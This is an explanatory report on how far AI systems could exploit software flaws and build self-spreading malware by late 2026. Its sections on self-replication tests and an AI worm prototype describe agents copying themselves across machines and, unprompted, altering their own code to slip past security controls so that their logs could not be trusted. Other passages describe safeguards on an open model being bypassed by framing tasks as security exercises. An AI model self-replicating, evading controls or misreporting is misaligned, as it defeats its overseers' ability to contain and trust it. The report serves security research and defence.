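Agents are getting better at finding such flaws. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The attack took several flaws, whereas an ExploitGym task starts with one.

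The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, where they may have to find the flaw as well as exploit it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with between 14% and 17% at each level for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so what people find difficult is only a rough guide to what will stop an AI system. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, which Irregular calls elite.

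## Can AI systems exploit widely used software outside benchmarks?

A benchmark provides a chosen flaw and a prepared target, but real attackers need a flaw that is still exploitable in the version people are running. They can get a strong hint from fixes that the software maker has published but not yet delivered to users.

### Reading the fixes before users get them

Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's developers add each fix to the public code before users receive it in an update. They label security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them. During this period, which security researchers call the patch gap, anyone who recognizes a security fix despite its label knows about a flaw in a browser with 200 million users.

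*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3 could build such exploits for Firefox. GLM 5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. For each Firefox version, the model got a copy of the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on release day. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

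GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. New versions came out about once a week, so an attacker who needed two days would have had about five days to use the result before the next release. The stolen file could contain saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in. The test didn't require the model to install anything on the visitor's computer.

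*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the researchers told the model to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the stable release, and that it worked alone from there. It recognised which changes were security fixes, chose the flaws and decided how to combine them.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of this experimentation, but one targeting the current version could use the live internet instead of recreating what was public on an earlier date.

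Many of the model's attempts also failed. In one, it used a memory bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections still kept it from accessing the file. It worked out why its attempts crashed, gave up on some approaches, and added more stages until the attack worked.

To exploit the most recent versions, the model needed a flaw that nobody had made public, in addition to what it learned from published fixes. Cornelißen reports that it found the same flaw again in every attempt. Mozilla fixed this flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder, so the model's six successes out of six may not carry over to later versions. Still, the model found an unknown flaw, which is harder than understanding a published fix.

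Similar attacks on Chrome failed after using about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

Attackers can exploit the patch gap even when the source code is secret, because they can compare the compiled program before and after an update. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. The model turned 8 of them into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude could write only crude Firefox exploits, in a few cases, and only after researchers removed the sandbox and some other protections.

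Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, but GLM 5.3 was restricted briefly. In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model by letting it practise security tasks and was giving access only to chosen partners. By the end of the month, anyone could download it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience supports their finding. When Epoch AI's researchers presented the task as a security exercise, no provider's safeguards stopped them.

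### Five attacks by an unreleased model

Anthropic gave a stronger, unreleased research model the harder task of finding unknown flaws and building attacks from them. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five results from several months of this work.

| Target | What the attack achieved | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
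| Chrome | Combined four flaws, escaped the sandbox and opened another program on the computer | A user who opens a malicious page |
| Safari | Got around the rule that stops one website from reading another's data | A user who opens a malicious page |
| Android | Copied photos and other files from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB cable |
| Windows | Repeatedly crashed a server, without reading its data | A server that accepts HTTP/3, a recent web protocol |
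| Linux | Took full control of a server without a password | A particular network configuration |

The table draws on InternetUA's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* (2026). The "in seconds" in its headline fits only the running time of the finished Chrome attack, which took longer to develop. Ticong (2026) identifies the locked phone as a Pixel 9 in *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms*. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), the makers have patched the flaws Anthropic reported.

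The five attacks differ greatly in seriousness. Those on Chrome and Linux let an attacker run programs, which can then install malware. The Windows attack only takes a server out of service, and the Android attack doesn't work from far away.

Anthropic concludes that the model can create sophisticated exploits with many steps. The Chrome result supports this best, because escaping the sandbox was the step that stopped most models in ExploitBench. It also shows that AI could do more that month than GLM 5.3's failure on Chrome suggested.

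How much the model did alone is less clear than in Epoch AI's test. InternetUA describes it as highly autonomous, but members of Anthropic's security team ran the work and presumably chose the targets. Five successes also don't give a success rate without the number of targets tried. The model would be much less reliable if it succeeded on five of fifty targets than on five of six.

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its security model GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and wrote 948 working exploits. If each exploit used a different one of those flaws, the model exploited 55% of them. These exploits give full control of a machine to someone who can already run programs on it, so an outsider would first need a way to do that.

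Few people can use these models now. But Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did about half a year earlier. If that gap holds, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as the one in Anthropic's tests sometime in 2027.

### What Google saw attackers do

Developers can test a model's abilities directly in the laboratory. Evidence about how criminals use models is patchier, because investigators usually have to reconstruct what happened from the traces criminals leave.

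In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit was a script that used an unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Several criminal groups were planning to use the script against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and says it "may have" prevented the attack.

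Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. It inferred this from the exploit script, which had textbook formatting, a large number of explanatory comments and an invented severity score, and did not observe the model being used. Google didn't think the model was its own Gemini.

The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person who found the flaw by hand and then asked a chatbot for the code would have left the same traces. Google's other reason is the kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption the tool's developer had written in about when to trust a user.

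Suppose the hotel's staff log in with a password and a phone code, but the programmer lets the front desk's computer skip the code. If the server accepts any request labelled as coming from the front desk, a thief with a stolen password can add that label and skip the code too. The server is running as programmed and doesn't crash, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes finds nothing. A language model can find the mistake by reading the source code and comparing it with what a login check is meant to do.

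Searching for these flaws has to rely on prior knowledge instead of feedback. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. So Google's inference is plausible, though people have been finding such flaws for decades.

Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a North Korean group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. It also found a group with suspected links to China using AI agents to search for flaws at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. Google does not report that this group broke into either company. It says attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

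By November, Google was describing more independent systems. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both state-backed groups and criminals were using frameworks in which several AI agents share the work of an intrusion, and that one such framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself. Google observed these frameworks being used in real attacks, but how independently they acted is harder to establish. To the victim, a step chosen by an agent can look just like one chosen by a person, so investigators need the attackers' own tools or records to tell the difference.

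Fast exploitation is not a reliable sign of AI either. In September 2026, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store their code, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The flaw let anyone read files from the server without logging in. Flaws like this are often simple enough that a skilled person could exploit them within a day without AI.

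Models have also broken into real companies without any criminal involved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how misconfigured security tests in 2026 let Claude models reach three organisations' systems.

### Why more exploits may not mean more harm

An exploit does no damage until someone uses it, and a criminal also has to choose targets, avoid detection and make money from the break-in. Anthropic acknowledges that a real campaign needs other resources, but considers exploit writing the step that a shortage of expertise has limited most. If so, making exploits easier to write removes an important obstacle but leaves the others in place.

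Counts of the flaws that attackers exploit are hard to interpret as a measure of harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), describes an exponential rise in vulnerabilities. If the number recorded in a year doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share that attackers are known to have exploited stayed at 1.4%, the number known to have been exploited would also double, from 700 to 1,400.

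If the share of flaws that attackers used had stayed at about 1.4% while the total rose from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they used would have doubled from about 700 to about 1,400. The share should have fallen if AI had mostly added trivial flaws in software that nobody bothers to attack. But a steady share wouldn't prove that attackers used AI to exploit the additional flaws, because defenders who publish more flaws also give attackers more to choose from.

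The share may be steady because attackers have little need for most new flaws or can't make use of them. Many computers still run old software with well-known holes, and a stolen password often works as well as a new flaw. Even the zero-day that Google found in May only worked for someone who already had a valid username and password. A criminal group with only enough staff to extort ten companies a month also gains little from being able to break into a thousand.

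The statistics also lag behind actual attacks. Investigators may learn of an attack months later, or never. Somebody who visited a page like the one GLM 5.3 built would see no download, warning or request for permission. If attackers used 2% of a year's flaws, but investigators had detected only 70% of those cases by the end of that year, the recorded share would be 1.4%. The delay matters more when the number of flaws is rising quickly, because a larger share of them are recent.

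Both explanations could be partly right. Later counts for the same year would help separate them, because a large lag would make the share rise well above the first figure. The rise would have to exceed the usual late additions to earlier years' counts.

A series of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, including one in GitLab, earned the month the name "Black October" and gave people reason to worry that harm was coming. Lambert treats it as the moment when the risks began to materialise. The people who respond to attacks were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the exchange Binance, but doesn't consider the cryptocurrency industry a good indicator, since hackers were robbing it long before these models existed.

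### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders can use the same models. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to its strongest security models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. The project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

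Fixing them has gone much more slowly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Seven months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers but not yet fixed. That is a fix rate of about 4%, but it can't be applied to all 129,000 flaws, because the ledger covers only a small part of them and companies may have fixed others in their own software without announcing it.

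Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also see fixing bugs as the bottleneck. A maintainer has to confirm that the report is right, change the code without breaking anything, test the change and release it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and if a model sends them fifty good reports in a week, they have to do this work for each one.

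Models can also propose fixes. GPT-6 Cyber suggested one for each of the 81 new flaws it found in Firefox, and EconoTimes reports that Mozilla has begun sending out updates. But suggested fixes need careful checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of feedback. They counted a fix as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without damaging the program's normal behaviour.

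Few fixes met this standard. Some blocked only part of the problem, and others passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The six flaws were difficult and don't represent the whole backlog, and stronger models have come out since. Mierczuk and colleagues still consider models useful for this work if experienced engineers who know the code supervise them closely.

Fixing a flaw is difficult partly because a fix has to do more than an exploit. If the hotel's server copies names in three places without checking their length, an attacker needs only one of those places, but the maintainer has to find and repair all three and still let guests with long names book a room.

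Clearing the backlog also creates a new risk, because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to release, to release them sooner, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that may still be too slow when a model needs less than two days to produce an exploit. According to Cornelißen, the researchers worry most about router firmware and phone operating systems, where fixes often take weeks or months to reach users.

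## Can AI systems produce malware that installs and spreads itself?

The web pages that GLM 5.3 built for Epoch AI stole a file but installed nothing. The question in the 2018 essay was about a program that installs itself on another computer and continues from there. That involves three different tasks: a model writing malware that a person describes, a model installing an existing program on a machine it can reach, and a program spreading unaided by choosing a new way into each machine. Models could do the first in 2023, with a good deal of help. The best demonstration of the third was in 2026, on a network whose designers had made every machine vulnerable.

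### Writing malware to a description

In May 2023, Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues (2023), in *An Attacker's Dream?*, asked three systems based on OpenAI's models to write seven malware programs and two attack tools. The simpler ones, such as a program that records what someone types, had up to about 100 lines of code, and the others had up to about 400. The researchers got each one working within 90 minutes, including debugging.

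Almost every program needed debugging, which took 25 to 42 minutes on average, depending on the system. Some only lacked an address or a library, while others had logic errors. The description of the program also mattered. Auto-GPT, an early agent that broke a goal into smaller tasks by itself, wrote no code in any of the nine cases when the goal was just to write a certain kind of malware. When the researchers listed what the program should do, it wrote code for all nine. People therefore still provided the specification and much of the checking.

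On average, only 13% of the scanners on VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with many antivirus products, flagged the programs. Asking the models to disguise the code mostly made detection more likely, because antivirus companies had known the disguises for years.

By the end of 2025, AI could write far larger malware. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes Linux malware that had more than 88,000 lines of code and was working a week after its developer began. The security company's researchers first assumed that a well-funded group was behind it, but then found files that the developer had left exposed on a server. These included instructions to an AI coding assistant and a plan that divided 30 weeks of work among three teams. The teams probably never existed. One person seems to have given the assistant an outline and a small existing program, had it write detailed specifications,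 and then had it build the malware in stages, with tests for each.

This is close to how Sumner moved Bun to Rust, and it probably worked for the same reasons. Check Point Research gave the specifications to the same kind of assistant and got code that resembled VoidLink's. But VoidLink's developer was evidently skilled and did the final testing, so VoidLink is better evidence of how much AI can speed up an expert than of what a beginner could produce.

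Attackers also use less carefully made code. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that an intruder used in June 2026 to list the users and computers on a company's network. The script's title included "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions had failed, and the code still contained a placeholder for a server's name. Even so, the script could find the right server and collect the list. It played no part in the break-in, because the intruder had logged in with a stolen password.

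It is hard to say how common or reliable such malware is. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's main security software. About 97% existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal, and most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on these figures.

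However, 12 out of 405 isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to attack a customer with most of these samples, and some contained no AI and only posed as an AI product. We would also need the same figure for ordinary malware, much of which presumably never reaches these customers either. The sample can also include only malware that analysts could link to AI, and Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) warns that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums. If VoidLink's developer had been more careful, analysts might still think a large team wrote it.

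### Installing a working copy

Language models are hard to install because they are huge and need expensive hardware. A worm would also have to carry one to determine its next steps without outside help. Tests of self-replication, in which a model sets up a copy of itself or of another model, are therefore a demanding version of the second task.

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the separate skills involved, including obtaining a model's files, renting a server, running the model there and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up a copy and keep it running.

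The tests are simplified and mostly cover each stage separately. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would have only a 13% chance of completing them all. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

A few months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, combined the stages in one test. The agent faced a web application with a single easy flaw, which it could exploit to find a password for the server. It had to take control of the server, copy a language model onto it, and get the copy to answer a request. The Claude models installed Qwen, a freely available model, because they have no access to their own files. The Qwen model in the last column installed a copy of itself.

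| Runs that reached each stage | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 | 48 |
| Took full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
| Copied the model onto it | 8 | 32 | 35 | 27 |
| Started the copy | 4 | 26 | 34 | 16 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) | 16 (33%) |

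The three Claude models broke in almost every time, so nearly all of the improvement between them was in installation. Installation is ordinary system administration, where most mistakes produce an error message. General progress in programming is probably enough to explain the gain.

Air and colleagues made the break-in deliberately easy. They told the agent which server to attack, and the server's only defence was the flawed application's login. Real web applications rarely store a password for the whole server, so an attacker would usually need further steps. A run also counted as a success as soon as the copy responded, which doesn't show that the copy would survive a restart.

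In one run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. We can't estimate a success rate from one run, but in repeated trials with a larger Qwen model, the first copy succeeded in 19% of runs, the second in 9% and the third in 6%. The falling rates may not mean that the copies were getting worse, because each step had a different target. With one try at each step, all three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but a real program could keep trying.

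### A worm that chooses its own way in

WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Computers with the patch were safe from that attack. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a prototype worm that writes its own attacks instead of using a fixed list. Each copy examines the machines it can reach, works out what weaknesses one of them might have, and tailors an attack to it.

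The worm's decisions come from a freely available language model, published in 2025, that fits on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Small models like this tend to repeat failed attacks or attempt a late step before an early one. The researchers therefore wrote software that provides much of the guidance the model lacks. It divides the attack into eight phases and lets the model move on only when it has achieved the current phase's goal. It also records what has failed, supplies notes on techniques that suit the situation, and makes the model drop an idea after repeated failures.

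The isolated test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices like those found in offices. Each had at least one planted weakness, such as a well-known old flaw, a default password or a bad configuration. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times. Each run started from one infected machine and lasted seven days.

On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses it had identified.

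A machine could get several attempts during the week, so the success rate of a single attempt is lower. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, gives rates of about 80% for finding the weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying the worm, and multiplies them:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

All three figures come from this study, but they measure slightly different things. The 53% is roughly the average with every machine weighted equally. The worm took control in 44% of all attempts, which include many failures on the hardest machines. The 88% matches 20.4 machines out of 23.1, so it may be a rate per machine after any number of tries. The overall rate is 0.44 × 0.88, or 39%, if the 44% already includes the attempts that never found the weakness, and about 32% if it doesn't. Either way, 37% is a fair summary.

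If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, five attempts on a machine would succeed at least once 90% of the time. The worm reached only 62% of the machines in a week, so some machines must have been much harder to infect than others, or the worm attacked them very few times.

When the worm failed to find a weakness, it had usually hallucinated one or focused on a harmless service. Two thirds of the failures in exploitation came from badly written attacks: the model chose the right approach but got the punctuation or settings wrong, or didn't carry a result from one step to the next. Another quarter occurred because the model identified the type of weakness but not its location. The worm did worst on web applications, Windows and stolen passwords, with success rates between 34% and 49%.

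The 88% figure for copying depended heavily on human work. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to set up the worm's software on a new machine on its own, so the researchers wrote tools that package the worm, install what it needs and start it. The model then only had to deal with whatever went wrong. Most copies were also much lighter than those in the Palisade test, because a copy on a machine without a suitable graphics chip sends its prompts to a machine that has one.

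Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), using published information that the researchers had added to its library. For two of the flaws, it included instructions for exploiting them. This shows that a worm could use new disclosures without retraining, but not that it could find new flaws itself.

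Guan and colleagues have not named the model or released the worm's code, and they left out parts of its decision process and most of its tools. They are setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access. They also built no features for hiding the worm or making it hard to remove, so the prototype falls short of the installation code discussed in the 2018 essay. The missing details should slow imitators, but Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that attackers already have a framework that exploits patched flaws without human input.

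### When a worm keeps spreading

By October 2026, Anthropic was also warning about AI worms, according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Worms*. Whether one would spread far outside a laboratory depends on a simple condition, the same one that applies to an infectious disease. Each copy must produce more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If R is that average, then roughly

R = a × v × p × T

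where a is the number of machines a copy attacks per day, v is the share of them that have a weakness it could use, p is its chance of success against such a machine, and T is the number of days before removal. The table assumes one attack a day and a 37% chance of success. The other numbers are invented.

| Machines with a usable weakness | Days before removal | New copies per copy (R) |
|---|---|---|
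| 100% | 7 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 1.5 |

The same worm, with the same capabilities, can spread widely or die out, depending on how many new copies each copy makes on average. If that number is 2.6, the fifth generation would have more than 100 copies, given enough machines. If it is 0.5, an outbreak that starts with one copy produces about one more and then dies out.

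We can't infer R in a real company from this experiment, because every machine in the laboratory had a weakness and could reach every other machine, there was no antivirus software, and no one removed any copies. Even R in the laboratory is hard to work out from the final count. Every copy except the first has exactly one parent, so a run that ends with 20 new copies always averages 20/21 children per copy, however fast the worm spread at first.

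**Detection** would make T smaller. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant in which the median time to detect an intrusion was 10 days. The worm reached half of its network in about five days, so at that pace it would have reached most of the network within the median detection time. But the median covers many intruders who were trying to hide, and the prototype didn't conceal its activity. It made unusual network connections, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same passwords everywhere. An attacker could make a worm that is harder to detect, but it would probably also be slower.

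Patching reduces v, but much less than it did for older worms. Suppose there are 20 common flaws, each present on 2% of machines, independently of the others. A worm that uses only one of them can attack 2% of the machines, and a patch for that flaw stops it completely. A worm that can use all 20 can attack 33%, and the same patch reduces this only to 32%. The quotation in the headline of Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, is true in that sense. Still, a company that patches most of its flaws, changes its default passwords and fixes its configurations could bring R below one without making every machine safe.

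The worm also needs machines that can run its language model. It can spread through ordinary machines, but none of its copies can plan anything unless at least one machine runs the model. To sustain itself on stolen hardware, it has to replace those machines as fast as defenders remove them. Only five of the 33 machines in the network (15%) counted as having a suitable graphics chip. The main experiment didn't test whether the worm could use those five, because a shared pool of chips ran the model throughout. In a separate test, the worm set up the model and a working copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts.

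With those two figures, a worm has to take over about 10 machines to gain one that can run the model. If only one machine in 100 had a suitable chip, it would have to take over about 145. Air and colleagues say that few internet servers have such hardware today, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to self-replication. An attacker could rent the hardware instead, but that would cost money, and the rental company could switch it off.

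Once defenders recognise one copy, they can search every other machine for the same signs, so T falls for all copies at once. They can also divide the network so that an infected laptop can't reach the servers, or disconnect the machines with graphics chips first. The prototype's copies can partly counter this by switching to another machine that runs the model and by attacking cleaned machines again. Nobody was trying to stop the prototype, so we don't know how well this would work.

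### Malware that improves itself

The 2018 essay warned that each newly infected computer could help improve the process that generates the malware. Several weaker versions of this have happened.

*AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Google had found at least five families of malware that use AI to change themselves and hide from defenders. A language model can vary the malware's disguise more than older self-scrambling viruses could vary theirs, but this does not make the malware better at breaking into systems.

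Guan and colleagues observed behavior closer to the scenario feared in the essay. On several occasions, after a failed attempt, the worm altered its own code to get around security controls on the machine it was running on, although they hadn't instructed it to do so. They therefore couldn't rely on the worm's own logs and had to check each machine independently. They had also put the barriers that contained the worm outside the virtual machines, where it couldn't change them.

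The copies also shared what they found, so if one discovered a password, the others could use it within moments. David Lie, a computer security professor who was familiar with the study but not directly involved, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that "because this is AI powered, it can learn". The worm did learn facts about the network it was in, but most of them would be useless in the next network, and its language model did not change. The worm also spread more slowly as the week went on, though this may only be because it was running out of machines that were easy to infect.

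To create the feedback loop the essay describes, a worm would have to use its successes to become a better attacker, either by training its model on them or by passing on the code changes that helped. Whether each attempt succeeded would be a useful reward for this, even with no partial credit. At a success rate of 37%, each result carries 0.95 bits of information, almost as much as the result of an evenly matched game of Go.

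The worm's small number of attempts is a bigger problem. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games, whereas the worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target and gained about 20 machines in a week. Training a language model also takes much more memory than running it, and suitable machines are already scarce. A worm with a million machines could make more attempts and would have more memory, but it would first have to spread that far without improving and without provoking a response that stopped it.

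An attacker doesn't need the loop to get better malware, because AI developers keep improving the models. In the Palisade test, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produced no working copies in 25 runs. Its successor, with the same size and hardware requirements, produced four in 31 runs. A worm's owner could get the same improvement just by downloading the newer model.
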